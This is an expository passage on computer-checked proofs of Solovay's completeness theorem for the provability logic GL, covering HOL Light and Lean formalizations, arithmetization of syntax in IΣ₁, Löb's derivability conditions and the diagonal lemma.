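For many modal logics, the standard completeness proof uses one large model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets. Such a set contains every formula or its negation, and the logic derives no contradiction from it. This fails for GL because GL is not compact: an infinite set of formulas can be consistent even though no world of any GL-model makes all of them true. With ◇B short for ¬□¬B, an example is

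◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), …

Any finite number of these formulas can be true together at a world of a finite GL-model, but making all of them true at one world requires an infinite chain.

For a formula A that GL does not prove, the remedy is to use only the subformulas of A and their negations. Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi formalized a proof of this kind in HOL Light, adapting it from a textbook by George Boolos. They published it in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* and expanded it in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*. The argument runs as follows.

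1. A world is a consistent set that contains B or ¬B for each subformula B of A, and nothing else. To find a world that contains ¬A, start with {¬A} and go through the subformulas, adding B if the result is consistent and ¬B otherwise.
2. Let w ≺ v if v contains both B and □B for every □B in w, and also contains some boxed formula that is not in w. The first condition makes the relation transitive, and the second makes it irreflexive.
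3. Let a variable be true at the worlds that contain it. Then the same holds for every subformula of A, so A is false at the world found in step 1. The proof is by induction, and the only hard case is a formula □B that is not in w. Here we need a world v with w ≺ v that contains ¬B.
4. To find v, collect ¬B, □B, and both C and □C for every □C in w. If this set is consistent, extend it to a world as in step 1. If it were inconsistent, GL would prove that the formulas C and □C together imply □B → B. By necessitation, distribution and □C → □□C, the formulas □C in w would imply □(□B → B), and by Löb's axiom they would imply □B. But w contains ¬□B, so w would be inconsistent.

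These models are much larger than necessary. The formula □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) has eight subformulas, counting itself, and 20 of the possible sets are consistent, which gives a model with 20 worlds and no root. Keeping only one world where the formula fails and the worlds accessible from it leaves 10 worlds, and unraveling these gives a tree of 22.

In HOL Light the worlds are lists, because lists are automatically finite and easy to handle by recursion. Order matters in a list, so each of the 20 sets corresponds to 8! = 40,320 lists, and the model has 806,400 worlds. This doesn't affect the proof, because nobody has to write the model down. Maggesi and Perini Brogi use a bisimulation to get from lists to sets, and to models whose worlds have any infinite type. A bisimulation pairs worlds of two models so that paired worlds agree on the variables and every step from one has a matching step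 from the other. Paired worlds then agree on all formulas.

Most of the work was reasoning within GL's axiom system, a part of the proof that textbooks usually skip. Maggesi and Perini Brogi had to prove about 120 lemmas in that system. HOL Light's automation handled many of them, but it sometimes failed to find even the obvious middle formula for chaining two implications. The proof is easy to reuse for other common modal logics, such as K and S4. Step 1 uses nothing specific to GL, and one mainly has to change the accessibility relation and redo step 4.

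### The cut-free sequent calculus in Lean

Saitou and Noguchi took another route, through a sequent calculus due to Sambin and Valentini. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ consists of two finite sets of formulas and means that if all formulas in Γ are true, then at least one in Δ is true. Proofs start from B ⇒ B and ⊥ ⇒ (with nothing on the right). The rules allow adding formulas on either side and introducing implications, and there is a single rule for the box:

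from □B, Γ, □Γ ⇒ B, infer □Γ ⇒ □B

Here □Γ is Γ with a box in front of each formula. The □B on the left of the premise corresponds to Löb's axiom: to prove □B, one may assume □B while proving B.

The calculus has no cut rule, which would allow a proof to go through an intermediate formula that is absent from the conclusion. As a result, every formula in a proof of ⇒ A is a subformula of A. We can look for a proof by applying the rules backwards, and a failed search gives a countermodel. For the running example it goes like this:

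1. The rules for the connectives reduce the problem to □(p ∨ q) ⇒ □p, □q. Read this as a description of world 1, with the formulas on the left true and those on the right false.
2. For □p to be false, p must be false at some accessible world. The box rule, applied backwards, gives □p, p ∨ q, □(p ∨ q) ⇒ p. Since p ∨ q is on the left, either p or q has to join it there. Adding p would make the sequent provable, so add q. This is world 3, where q is true and p is false.
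3. The same steps for □q give world 2, where p is true and q is false.

Neither new sequent has a boxed formula on the right, so the search ends with exactly the three-world model.

The University of Pennsylvania slides give the general proof in slightly different notation. The worlds are the unprovable sequents made of subformulas of A to which the rules for the connectives add no new formulas. Accessibility is defined as in step 2 of the HOL Light proof, applied to the formulas on the left. The hard case, where □B is on the right of a world w, takes one application of the box rule. The matching premise of the rule is unprovable, because otherwise the rule would give a proof of w. Extending this premise gives an accessible world where B is false.

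The calculation with Löb's axiom is still needed to prove that the box rule is valid in GL, which is one step in converting every sequent proof into a proof from GL's axioms. The arithmetical theorem needs only this direction of the conversion. If GL does not prove A, then the calculus does not prove ⇒ A, and the unprovable sequent yields a model.

Saitou and Noguchi also proved the other direction, where modus ponens corresponds to the cut rule. They eliminate cuts using models. A sequent provable with cut is true at every world of every finite GL-model, so by completeness it has a proof without cut. This argument shows that a cut-free proof exists but gives no procedure for transforming the original proof into one.

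The HOL Light approach needs no second proof system and extends easily to other modal logics. Saitou and Noguchi report that the sequent calculus simplified both the mathematics and the code, and they reuse it to prove other theorems about GL. For someone who only wants Solovay's theorem, the sequent calculus looks like less work, because most of the reasoning inside GL's axiom system reduces to checking a few rules once.

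### Ten equivalent descriptions of GL

The Lean development combines these results in one theorem. For every modal formula A, the following are equivalent:

1. A belongs to GL.
2. A has a proof from the axioms and rules of GL.
3. The sequent calculus without cut proves ⇒ A.
4. The sequent calculus with cut proves ⇒ A.
5. A labelled sequent calculus, in which formulas carry names of worlds, proves A.
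6. A is true at every world of every finite GL-model.
7. A is true at the root of every rooted finite GL-model.
8. A is true at the root of every finite GL-model that is a tree.
9. A is true at every world of every finite GL-model whose worlds are 0, 1, …, n − 1 for some n ≥ 1.
10. A is true at the root of every rooted model of the kind in 9.

The first two are the same by definition. The HOL Light proof established the equivalence with 6, and the arithmetical proof uses 7 and 8.

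The last two make it easier to work with concrete models. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and statements 6 to 8 cover only models whose type of worlds is in the same universe as α, the type of the variables. A small explicit model may therefore need lifting to the right universe before these statements apply, and Saitou and Noguchi found it tedious to do this each time. With statement 10, one can simply name the three worlds of the running example 0, 1 and 2.

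## Coding formulas and proofs inside arithmetic

The formalization needs an explicit formula Prov, and a theory that can prove facts about it, to turn the worlds of the countermodel into sentences of arithmetic. Building these is the main difficulty of the formalization.

### Why a weak theory has to prove facts about proofs

Take the distribution axiom, □(A → B) → (□A → □B). As a fact about PA it is trivial. Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, we write one after the other and add B by modus ponens. A proof assistant accepts this almost at once. But the soundness half of Solovay's theorem requires more, namely that the theory itself proves the corresponding sentence:

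IΣ₁ ⊢ Prov(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜B⌝))

Calculation is enough if PA proves both A → B and A, because Prov(⌜B⌝) is then a true Σ₁ sentence. But if PA does not prove A, IΣ₁ may be unable to refute the false sentence Prov(⌜A⌝).

IΣ₁ therefore has to prove the general result for arbitrary codes of proofs. The argument relies on basic facts about coded lists, such as that any two can be joined into a list containing the entries of the first followed by those of the second. IΣ₁ has to prove each of these facts using induction only for Σ₁ formulas, and they must hold for nonstandard numbers too.

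Saitou and Noguchi describe two obstacles to doing this directly. One is the work of writing the derivations. A derivation in IΣ₁ spells out every logical step, for formulas that can be pages long. In Lean, the user has to construct each derivation as data, without the tactics and libraries that make ordinary Lean proofs manageable.

The other obstacle is the lack of a canonical coding. A formalizer has to choose a way to code pairs, lists and variables, and then prove all the needed facts about that coding. Much of this work is intricate combinatorics that has nothing to do with logic.

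### Earlier formalizations of the incompleteness theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem does not require most of this work. Its proof only requires the theory to prove the results of particular calculations, for example that a given number codes a proof of a given sentence. The first three formalizations went no further than this theorem.

Shankar completed the earliest computer-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986, using the Boyer–Moore theorem prover. It concerns Z2, a theory of hereditarily finite sets. These are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite, so each is built from the empty set in finitely many steps. Pairs and lists are easy to build from such sets, which makes coding much simpler than with numbers. O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, points out that the result covers only finite extensions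 of Z2 and that Shankar's internal logic lets axioms introduce new symbols. Paper proofs show that such definitions are harmless, but Shankar had no computer-checked proof of this.

O'Connor's formal proof of incompleteness was the first for arithmetic. It uses Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and starts from NN, a theory with nine axioms about successor, addition, multiplication and order, and no induction. It shows that every consistent extension of NN is incomplete if its axioms form a decidable set that the extension can represent. O'Connor also proved in Coq that PA is consistent, and concluded that PA is incomplete.

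To code pairs, O'Connor used Cantor's pairing function, which sends (a, b) to a + (1 + 2 + … + (a + b)). For example, (2, 1) becomes 2 + (1 + 2 + 3) = 8. Lists were harder to code because the language has only addition and multiplication for describing them. O'Connor used Gödel's β-function, which depends on the Chinese remainder theorem.

Substitution caused the most trouble. Putting a term into a formula can require renaming a bound variable first, and the renamed formula may have a larger code than the original, so recursion on codes fails. O'Connor coded the entire computation of a substitution as a tree, calculated a bound on the tree's code, and searched for the code up to that bound. The development contained 46 files and about 45,000 lines.

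O'Connor's proof of the first incompleteness theorem does not yield the second. O'Connor explains that the second would follow from a proof of the first *in PA*, whereas the existing proof is *in Coq*. The 2005 paper only outlines how to continue. According to Saitou and Noguchi, O'Connor's implementation assumes as axioms several facts needed for the second theorem.

Harrison formalized the first theorem in HOL Light at about the same time. The result covers every theory that proves all true Σ₁ sentences. When O'Connor was writing, Harrison had not yet shown that any particular theory does so.

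Paulson was the first to formalize the second incompleteness theorem, using Isabelle. *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2014) describes the work for logicians, and *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) gives a more technical account. Paulson began the project after a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved the second theorem rigorously, and came to sympathize with that view. Even Świerczkowski's unusually detailed exposition, which the Isabelle proof follows, gives 34 technical definitions of coded syntax but only seven lines of proof that they are correct.

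Like Shankar, Paulson replaced numbers with hereditarily finite sets, so no number theory is needed inside the calculus. The theory, HF, has a symbol for the empty set and an operation x ◁ y that adds y to the set x as a member. Two axioms describe these, and an induction scheme expresses that every set arises from the empty set by adding members.

Paulson uses a shortcut for statements about particular codes. He defines each syntactic notion twice, once as a formula of HF and once, as a "shadow", in Isabelle's own logic. He proves what is needed about the shadow, using Isabelle's tools. HF then proves the corresponding formula, because it proves every true sentence of the kind that corresponds to Σ₁ sentences in arithmetic.

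The shortcut fails for general statements with variables, so Paulson derived these inside HF, almost one inference at a time. Proving that substitution has at most one result took nearly 500 lines. Proving that substituting into x ◁ y amounts to substituting into x and y separately took nearly 150, though it looks obvious. The second theorem required over 2,800 lines of such lemmas, much of them produced by cut and paste. Paulson avoided one derivation by adding a substitution rule to the coded calculus, because reconstructing the rule's derivation inside the provability predicate would have been infeasible. The extra rule does no harm, since Isabelle checks that the predicate still holds of exactly the theorems of HF.

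Both incompleteness theorems together took under 12,400 lines, about a quarter of the length of O'Connor's proof of the first, though line counts in different proof assistants are only roughly comparable. The set theory, HF, is equivalent to PA in that each can interpret the other. But a formalizer who wants Solovay's theorem for PA would still have to translate between the two, and would not get the result for IΣ₁, which is weaker. In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, Saitou, posting as Palalansoukî (2024), gave covering this weaker theory as the main advance of the Lean proof of the second theorem.

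Other projects avoided constructing a provability predicate. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel also used Isabelle, but worked with a partially specified logic. They list sufficient conditions on the logic and its provability predicate, then prove the theorems from them. This separates the short logical argument from the long coding argument. A result about a specific theory still requires verifying the conditions. Popescu and Traytel do this for hereditarily finite sets in two further developments, which they mention in *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2026). Saitou and Noguchi adopted the same separation for arithmetic.

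*An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) cites work by Dominik Kirst and co-authors, who used computability to prove versions of the first incompleteness theorem in Coq. If an axiom system for arithmetic were complete, a search through its proofs would decide every sentence, and this could be used to decide problems that no algorithm can decide. Making this precise usually involves defining algorithms and coding them, but in Coq's constructive logic one can treat Coq's own functions as the algorithms instead. The argument is short, but it doesn't yield any laws about provability that the theory itself proves.

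Bailitis's thesis at Saarland University goes further in this direction. It obtains provability predicates from Church's thesis, taken as an axiom about which functions are computable, and derives Löb's theorem from Löb's three conditions. The axiom gives a formula that holds of the provable sentences, but such a formula need not satisfy the three conditions, as Rosser's predicate shows, so they require a separate proof.

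### Working in a model instead of a calculus

Saitou and Noguchi wanted the laws of provability for a standard predicate in arithmetic, so they needed the coding. They avoided the derivations by using the completeness theorem of first-order logic, which states that a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of the theory. This is a different result from the completeness half of Solovay's theorem. Formalized Formal Logic, the project their work belongs to, includes a Lean proof of the first-order theorem.

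To show that IΣ₁ proves a sentence, the formalization takes an arbitrary model V of IΣ₁ and shows that the sentence is true in V. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees that a derivation in IΣ₁ exists, so it doesn't have to be written out. In Lean, V is a type with a zero, a one, addition, multiplication and an order, like an ordered structure in algebra, so all the usual tactics and many general lemmas from Lean's mathematical library work for it.

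Only induction needs special care. Lean's full induction on its own natural numbers does not cover the nonstandard elements of V, so induction in V has to come from the axioms of IΣ₁. Every proof by induction in V must therefore also show that a sufficiently simple formula defines the property in question.

Formalized Formal Logic's *Arithmetic*, a page of the project's documentation, illustrates the method with the theorem that 2ˣ exists for every x:

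1. Define the relation y = 2ˣ on V. This is the semantic definition.
2. Write a formula of arithmetic and prove that it defines this relation in every model. This is the syntactic definition.
3. Prove in V that every x has such a y. For x = 0, take y = 1. If y works for x, then 2y works for x + 1. The property "some y equals 2ˣ" is Σ₁, so IΣ₁ allows this induction.
4. Since V was arbitrary, the completeness theorem shows that IΣ₁ proves ∀x ∃y (y = 2ˣ), with the formula from step 2 in place of y = 2ˣ.

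Working in a model rather than in a derivation helps most with functions. The language of arithmetic has no symbol for 2ˣ or for substitution, so in a derivation one must extend the language or replace every mention of the function by a formula. In Paulson's calculus this meant proving 12 predicates single-valued. In a model, 2ˣ is a function from V to V, and one can write it inside other expressions.

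The method shows that a derivation exists without producing it, so it gives no information about the derivation's length. Saitou and Noguchi acknowledge that the syntactic approach would still be worth carrying out, because it is constructive and works in much weaker theories than IΣ₁.

### Exponentiation by a bounded formula

Coding long lists is easiest with powers of two, but the language has only addition and multiplication. The obvious definition of y = 2ˣ, that there is a list 1, 2, 4, … ending in y after x doublings, is circular because it already uses coded lists. O'Connor escaped the circle with the β-function. The Lean proof relies on a different recursion, which follows the binary digits of the exponent:

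- 2⁰ = 1
- 2²ⁿ = 2ⁿ · 2ⁿ
- 2²ⁿ⁺¹ = 2 · 2ⁿ · 2ⁿ

The computation of 2¹³ uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 6, 13 and the powers 1, 2, 8, 64, 8192. Each list has only five entries instead of fourteen, and each power is at most about the square root of the next, so the whole computation fits into numbers not much larger than the result. In the formula that Saitou and Noguchi print, the outermost quantifiers range only up to y⁴.

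The formula for y = 2ˣ has only bounded quantifiers, so checking it takes no open-ended search, and it can occur inside other formulas without making them more complex. Gaifman and Dimitracopoulos proved that such a formula exists. Induction for bounded formulas is enough to prove rules like 2ˣ⁺¹ = 2 · 2ˣ. The stronger induction of IΣ₁ is used only to prove that 2ˣ exists for every x.

### Finite sets as binary digits

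Every number can code a finite set. Let x ∈ y mean that the digit for 2ˣ in the binary expansion of y is 1. For example, 13 = 2³ + 2² + 2⁰, so it codes the set {0, 2, 3}. The members of this set also code sets: 0 codes the empty set, 2 codes {1} and 3 codes {0, 1}. This is Ackermann's coding, and it turns the natural numbers into the hereditarily finite sets. It lets a formalization use the sets that Shankar and Paulson found convenient while staying within arithmetic.

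New sets come from a comprehension principle, which Formalized Formal Logic's *ISigma1* states for Σ₁ and Π₁ properties (a Π₁ property is the negation of a Σ₁ property). For any such property P and any number a, there is an s below 2ᵃ whose members are exactly the numbers below a with property P. If P is "is prime" and a is 10, then s is 2² + 2³ + 2⁵ + 2⁷ = 172, the code of {2, 3, 5, 7}. The principle depends on the existence of 2ᵃ, since otherwise there might be no number large enough to code the set.

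We can then define unions, functions and sequences in the usual way. A function is a set of pairs, and a sequence of length l is a function on {0, …, l − 1}. For example, the sequence (5, 7) is the set {⟨0, 5⟩, ⟨1, 7⟩}, where ⟨x, y⟩ is the number that codes the pair. Sequences let us define functions by recursion. Given a starting value and a Σ₁ rule for computing f(u + 1) from u and f(u), there is a Σ₁ function f that has this starting value and satisfies the rule.

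Numbers are also more convenient than sets for the proof of the second incompleteness theorem, which requires a function from objects to codes of their names. Each natural number has a standard name, the numeral 1 + 1 + … + 1, but a set has many names in HF because one can add its members in any order. Paulson considered ordering the sets by the same correspondence with binary numbers, but found that developing it inside HF would be laborious, so he used a relation between sets and their names instead.

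### Formulas as codes

The project's documentation gives the exact codes for formulas. In this table, p and q are codes, and v is a sequence of k coded terms.

| Formula | Code |
|---|---|
| R(v), for a relation symbol R | ⟨0, R, k, v⟩ + 1 |
| not R(v) | ⟨1, R, k, v⟩ + 1 |
| ⊤ (true) | ⟨2, 0⟩ + 1 |
| ⊥ (false) | ⟨3, 0⟩ + 1 |
| p ∧ q | ⟨4, p, q⟩ + 1 |
| p ∨ q | ⟨5, p, q⟩ + 1 |
| ∀p | ⟨6, p⟩ + 1 |
| ∃p | ⟨7, p⟩ + 1 |

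The table has no line for the negation of a compound formula, since negation is an operation that moves inward: ¬(p ∧ q) is the formula ¬p ∨ ¬q, and ¬∀p is ∃¬p. Palalansoukî chose this because it suits the Tait calculus, a proof system with few rules.

The quantifiers also have no variable names. A bound variable is a number that counts quantifiers outward, so #0 belongs to the nearest quantifier and #1 to the next one. The sentence ∀x ∃y (x < y) becomes ∀∃(#1 < #0). Free variables are separate, so substitution never requires renaming bound variables, and this renaming was O'Connor's worst problem. Paulson's codes also use numbered variables, although the variables in his formulas have names.

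### A fixed-point theorem for inductive definitions

Textbooks define formulas inductively. Atomic formulas are formulas, p ∧ q is a formula if p and q are, and so on, and nothing else is a formula. This describes the smallest class closed under certain rules, but IΣ₁ cannot quantify over infinite classes. Paulson handled each notion separately, using a formula about sequences that build the object step by step. Saitou and Noguchi proved one general theorem and applied it to terms, formulas and proofs.

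Let Φ be an operation that takes a class C of elements of V and returns everything that the rules produce from C in one step. For formulas, Φ(C) contains all the atomic formulas, their negations, ⊤ and ⊥, and it contains p ∧ q, p ∨ q, ∀p and ∃p for all p and q in C. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Definability:** for finite sets c, the relation x ∈ Φ(c) is Δ₁.
- **Monotonicity:** if C is contained in C′, then Φ(C) is contained in Φ(C′).
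- **Finiteness:** if x is in Φ(C), then for some m it is already in Φ(C′), where C′ consists of the members of C below m.

Under these conditions there is a Σ₁ class Fix with Φ(Fix) = Fix, which we can construct in stages. Stage 0 is the empty set, and stage s + 1 consists of the numbers up to s that Φ produces from stage s. Each stage is a finite set coded by a single number, so recursion gives a Σ₁ function from s to stage s. A number belongs to Fix if some stage contains it. Finding that stage may take an unbounded search, which is why Fix is only Σ₁ so far.

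A fourth condition, strong finiteness, improves this to Δ₁. It requires that m can always be x itself, so that whether Φ produces x depends only on smaller numbers. Then x appears by stage x + 1 or not at all, and a calculation of known length settles the question. Formulas satisfy the condition because a formula has a larger code than any of its parts. (The "+ 1" in the table ensures that the code is strictly larger.)

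Strong finiteness also gives structural induction for Σ₁ and Π₁ properties. If, whenever all members of a class C within Fix have such a property, all members of Φ(C) have it too, then every member of Fix has it. For formulas, this is the usual induction on the structure of the formula, and it also holds for nonstandard formulas.

The result needs to be Δ₁, not merely Σ₁, because the theorem applies only to Δ₁ rules and the definitions build on each other. The rules for proofs refer to formulas, and the rules for formulas refer to terms, so each notion must be Δ₁ before the next definition can use it.

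### Blueprints, constructions and what Lean does automatically

The fixed-point theorem produces a class in one model V, but the completeness theorem concerns a single sentence that is true in all models. If "proof" were defined only as a class in each model, no single formula would define it in all of them, and a statement such as IΣ₁ ⊬ Con(IΣ₁) would not make sense. The Lean code therefore splits every inductive definition into two parts.

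The first part, the Blueprint, contains only syntax:

```
structure Blueprint (k : ℕ) where
  core : 𝚫₁.Semisentence (k + 2)
```

A blueprint is one Δ₁ formula, `core`, with k + 2 free variables for the element x, the code c of a finite set, and k parameters. It expresses x ∈ Φ(c) and does not refer to any model.

The second part, the Construction, is specific to a particular model V. It consists of the operation Φ on V, a proof that `core` defines Φ on finite sets, and a proof that Φ is monotone. Finiteness and strong finiteness are separate conditions that the user proves afterwards. The library uses the blueprint to build an explicit formula for Fix, which is the same for all models, and then obtains the theorems about Fix in V from the construction. Definitions by recursion are divided in the same way, and their blueprint has two formulas, one for the starting value and one for the step.

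Lean also automates most of the routine proofs about definability. A property built from Σ₁ relations using "and", "or", "there exists" and bounded quantifiers is also Σ₁, and finding the proof is mechanical. Saitou and Noguchi use Aesop, a general proof-search tactic for Lean, to find such proofs. In the 2ˣ example, this covers the claim in step 3 that the property is Σ₁. The user doesn't see a formula unless an explicit one is needed.

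Choosing the codes and proving lemmas about them is still manual work. Saitou and Noguchi say their method largely removes the first obstacle, the burden of derivations, but only reduces the second to a manageable size.

### The standard provability predicate

Proofs are the last of the inductive definitions. A derivation in the Tait calculus establishes a finite set s of formulas, which means that at least one formula in s is true. There are ten rules, and Formalized Formal Logic lists a code for each. The code of a derivation starts with the set s that it establishes, followed by the number of the last rule and the data for that rule. Three of the ten rules show the pattern:

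- **Conjunction:** ⟨s, 2, p, q, d₁, d₂⟩ + 1 is a derivation of s if s contains p ∧ q, d₁ is a derivation of s ∪ {p}, and d₂ is a derivation of s ∪ {q}.
- **Cut:** ⟨s, 8, p, d₁, d₂⟩ + 1 is a derivation of s if d₁ is a derivation of s ∪ {p} and d₂ is a derivation of s ∪ {¬p}. This rule does the work of modus ponens.
- **Axiom:** ⟨s, 9, p⟩ + 1 is a derivation of s if s contains p and p is an axiom of T.

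The axiom rule uses the Δ₁ definition of T's axioms. The smaller derivations d₁ and d₂ occur inside the code of the larger one, so strong finiteness holds again, and "d is a derivation of s" is Δ₁. The provability predicate then takes one more quantifier:

Prov_T(x) := some d is a derivation of {x}

This is a Σ₁ formula, with the same shape as the informal definition of Prov.

Two theorems relate Prov_T to actual proofs. If T proves σ, then Prov_T(⌜σ⌝) is true in every model of IΣ₁, and so IΣ₁ proves it. This is the first of Löb's derivability conditions. Conversely, if Prov_T(⌜σ⌝) is true in the standard natural numbers, then T proves σ. The second theorem does not extend to all models, because a nonstandard model may contain a "derivation" of ⊥.

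One more tool depends on the coding, the diagonal lemma, which produces self-referential sentences. For every formula θ(x) there is a sentence F such that IΣ₁ proves F ↔ θ(⌜F⌝). Its proof is also a good example of what working in models saves. Let sub(a, b) be the code that results from taking the formula with code a and replacing its free variable by the numeral for b. Let D(x) be a formula expressing that θ holds of sub(x, x), let t be the code of D, and let F be D(t), with the numeral for t in place of x. Then sub(t, t) is the code of F, and in any model V:

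F is true ⇔ D holds of t ⇔ θ holds of sub(t, t) ⇔ θ holds of ⌜F⌝

The completeness theorem turns this chain into a proof in IΣ₁. Paulson's version of the lemma uses the same idea, but sub is not a function in the HF calculus, so Paulson had to express it as a relation and prove inside HF that the relation is single-valued. The diagonal lemma then took another 25 lines of what he calls tricky reasoning.

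## Proving the laws of provability and the soundness half

Once the standard provability predicate is defined as an explicit formula, proving the soundness half of Solovay's theorem means proving that this predicate obeys the axioms and rules of GL. This follows from three laws and one self-referential sentence.

### The derivability conditions

Let T be a theory that extends IΣ₁ and has a Δ₁ definition of its axioms, such as PA. From here on, □σ also abbreviates the arithmetical sentence Prov_T(⌜σ⌝). Löb's three conditions, for all arithmetical sentences σ and π, are:

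- **D1:** if T ⊢ σ, then IΣ₁ ⊢ □σ.
- **D2:** IΣ₁ ⊢ □(σ → π) → (□σ → □π).
- **D3:** IΣ₁ ⊢ □σ → □□σ.

*Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, by Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, states all three laws with T in place of IΣ₁. Saitou and Noguchi use the version above, which is stronger because the weak base theory IΣ₁ proves these laws about every T, however strong T is.

The construction of the predicate already established D1. D2 follows from the cut rule, which in any model V of IΣ₁ combines coded derivations of σ → π and of σ into a derivation of π.

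D3 takes much more work to prove. If □σ is true in V, some element d codes a derivation of σ. For □□σ to be true, V must also contain a code for a second derivation, whose conclusion is the sentence "some number codes a derivation of σ". When d is an ordinary number, the second derivation consists of the calculation that checks d, written out in full. But d may be nonstandard, and then there is no actual calculation to write out, so we need a general argument that V contains a code for the second derivation. Because the formula for "d codes a derivation of σ" is enormous, the usual approach is to prove a more general result that does not depend on the formula's details.

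### Provable Σ₁-completeness

The general result is that IΣ₁ ⊢ σ → □σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ. Since □σ is itself a Σ₁ sentence, D3 is a special case. The Lean version is about models:

```
theorem sigma_one_complete (hσ : Hierarchy Σ 1 σ) :
    V↓[ℒₒᵣ] ⊨ σ → Provable T (⌜σ⌝ : V)
```

If σ is Σ₁ and true in V, then V contains a derivation of σ from the axioms of T. This is stronger than the familiar fact that T proves every true Σ₁ sentence, because it also covers nonstandard models in which a false Σ₁ sentence, such as □⊥ for PA, is true.

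The restriction to Σ₁ sentences is necessary. Suppose PA proved Con(PA) → □Con(PA). By the second incompleteness theorem, formalized in PA, □Con(PA) implies □⊥, which is the negation of Con(PA). PA would then prove Con(PA) → ¬Con(PA), and hence the false Σ₁ sentence ¬Con(PA).

The proof has to deal with formulas that contain free variables, because the parts of a sentence usually do. For an element a of V, let ȧ be its numeral, the term 1 + 1 + … + 1 with a ones. (If a is nonstandard, this is a coded term of nonstandard length.) The claim is that whenever a Σ₁ formula φ is true of a, V contains a derivation of φ(ȧ), and similarly for several variables. The argument goes through the ways of building φ:

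1. **Equations and inequalities.** If a + b = c, we get a derivation of ȧ + ḃ = ċ by induction on b. The case b = 0 is an axiom, and a derivation for b extends to one for b + 1 by adding 1 on both sides. Multiplication, order and the negated versions are similar.
2. **"And" and "or".** We combine the derivations of the parts. Negation needs no case of its own, because in this syntax it occurs only in front of equations and inequalities.
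3. **"There exists".** If ∃x φ(x) is true, some a satisfies φ. We take the derivation of φ(ȧ) and add one step.
4. **"For all x below b".** Suppose φ is true of every element below b. By induction on c, for c up to b, V contains a derivation of "φ(x) for all x below ċ". For c = 0 there is nothing below c, which T can prove. To get from c to c + 1, we add the derivation of φ(ċ) and use the fact that x < c + 1 means x < c or x = c.

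The argument uses two kinds of induction. The induction on the structure of φ takes place outside arithmetic, over an actual formula with finitely many parts, so it is unrestricted. The inductions in steps 1 and 4 run over elements of V, and IΣ₁ allows them because "V contains a derivation of …" is a Σ₁ property.

T must also prove the simple facts about addition and order that the derivations use. The Lean proof of D3 therefore assumes that T extends PA⁻, a finite, induction-free list of axioms for the arithmetical operations. D1 and D2 hold without this assumption.

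### Löb's theorem, line by line

Given any sentence A, the diagonal lemma applied to the formula Prov_T(x) → A produces a sentence L, called a fixed point of the formula, with

IΣ₁ ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A)

So L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". Here is the whole proof that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → A) | fixed point |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | D1 applied to line 1 |
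| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | D2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | D2 again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □A | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □A → A | assumption |
| 8 | □L → A | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | line 8 and fixed point |
| 10 | □L | D1 applied to line 9 |
| 11 | A | lines 8 and 10 |

IΣ₁ proves the first six lines for every sentence A. We use the assumption only at line 7, and from there on the proof takes place in T. Line 10 uses the fact that T has proved L by line 9. It does not use an implication from L to □L, which we do not have, since L need not be a Σ₁ sentence.

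### The version inside arithmetic

Löb's axiom in GL corresponds to a single sentence that IΣ₁ proves:

IΣ₁ ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A

The same L works, and line 6 does most of the job:

1. D1 applied to line 6 gives □(□L → □A).
2. If □(□A → A) also holds, D2 lets us chain the two implications inside the box, which gives □(□L → A).
3. By the fixed-point equivalence, □L → A implies L. With D1 and D2, □(□L → A) therefore implies □L.
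4. By line 6, □L implies □A.

GL derives □A → □□A from its other axioms, but the derivation uses Löb's axiom. In arithmetic, the same argument shows that any predicate satisfying D1, D2 and the arithmetized version of Löb's theorem also satisfies D3. A formalizer who wants to avoid proving D3 directly must therefore prove the arithmetized Löb's theorem without using D3.

### Matching GL to arithmetic

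Each axiom and rule of GL now has its arithmetical counterpart:

| In GL | In arithmetic |
|---|---|
| propositional tautologies | tautologies of first-order logic |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | D2 |
| □(□A → A) → □A | Löb's theorem inside arithmetic |
| □A → □□A, if taken as an axiom | D3 |
| modus ponens | modus ponens |
| necessitation | D1 |

Soundness follows by induction on the length of a proof in GL. Let f be any realization. If A is an axiom, IΣ₁ proves f_T(A) by the table. If A follows from B and B → A, then IΣ₁ proves the translations of both and therefore f_T(A). If A is □B and follows from B by necessitation, then IΣ₁ proves f_T(B), so T proves it too, and D1 gives IΣ₁ ⊢ □f_T(B).

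The result is more general than the soundness half needs, because IΣ₁ itself proves f_T(A) whenever *GL ⊢ A*. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states it in this form. In the notation for relative provability logics, GL is contained in PL_T(U) for every U that extends IΣ₁. The argument does not require T to be consistent or Σ₁-sound. If T has finite height n, it proves □ⁿ⊥ by the definition of height, so every theorem of GL + □ⁿ⊥ is also a law for T.

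Soundness also turns short modal derivations into theorems of arithmetic that would be laborious to prove directly. For example, GL proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, so IΣ₁ proves the second incompleteness theorem for T, even if T is far stronger than IΣ₁.

### Fixed points for several sentences and with parameters

The proof of Löb's theorem needs one self-referential sentence, while the completeness half needs one for each world of the countermodel, and these sentences refer to one another in their definitions. Saitou and Noguchi therefore prove two stronger versions of the diagonal lemma.

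One version handles several sentences at once. Given formulas θ₁(x, y) and θ₂(x, y), there are sentences F₁ and F₂ such that IΣ₁ proves

F₁ ↔ θ₁(⌜F₁⌝, ⌜F₂⌝) and F₂ ↔ θ₂(⌜F₁⌝, ⌜F₂⌝)

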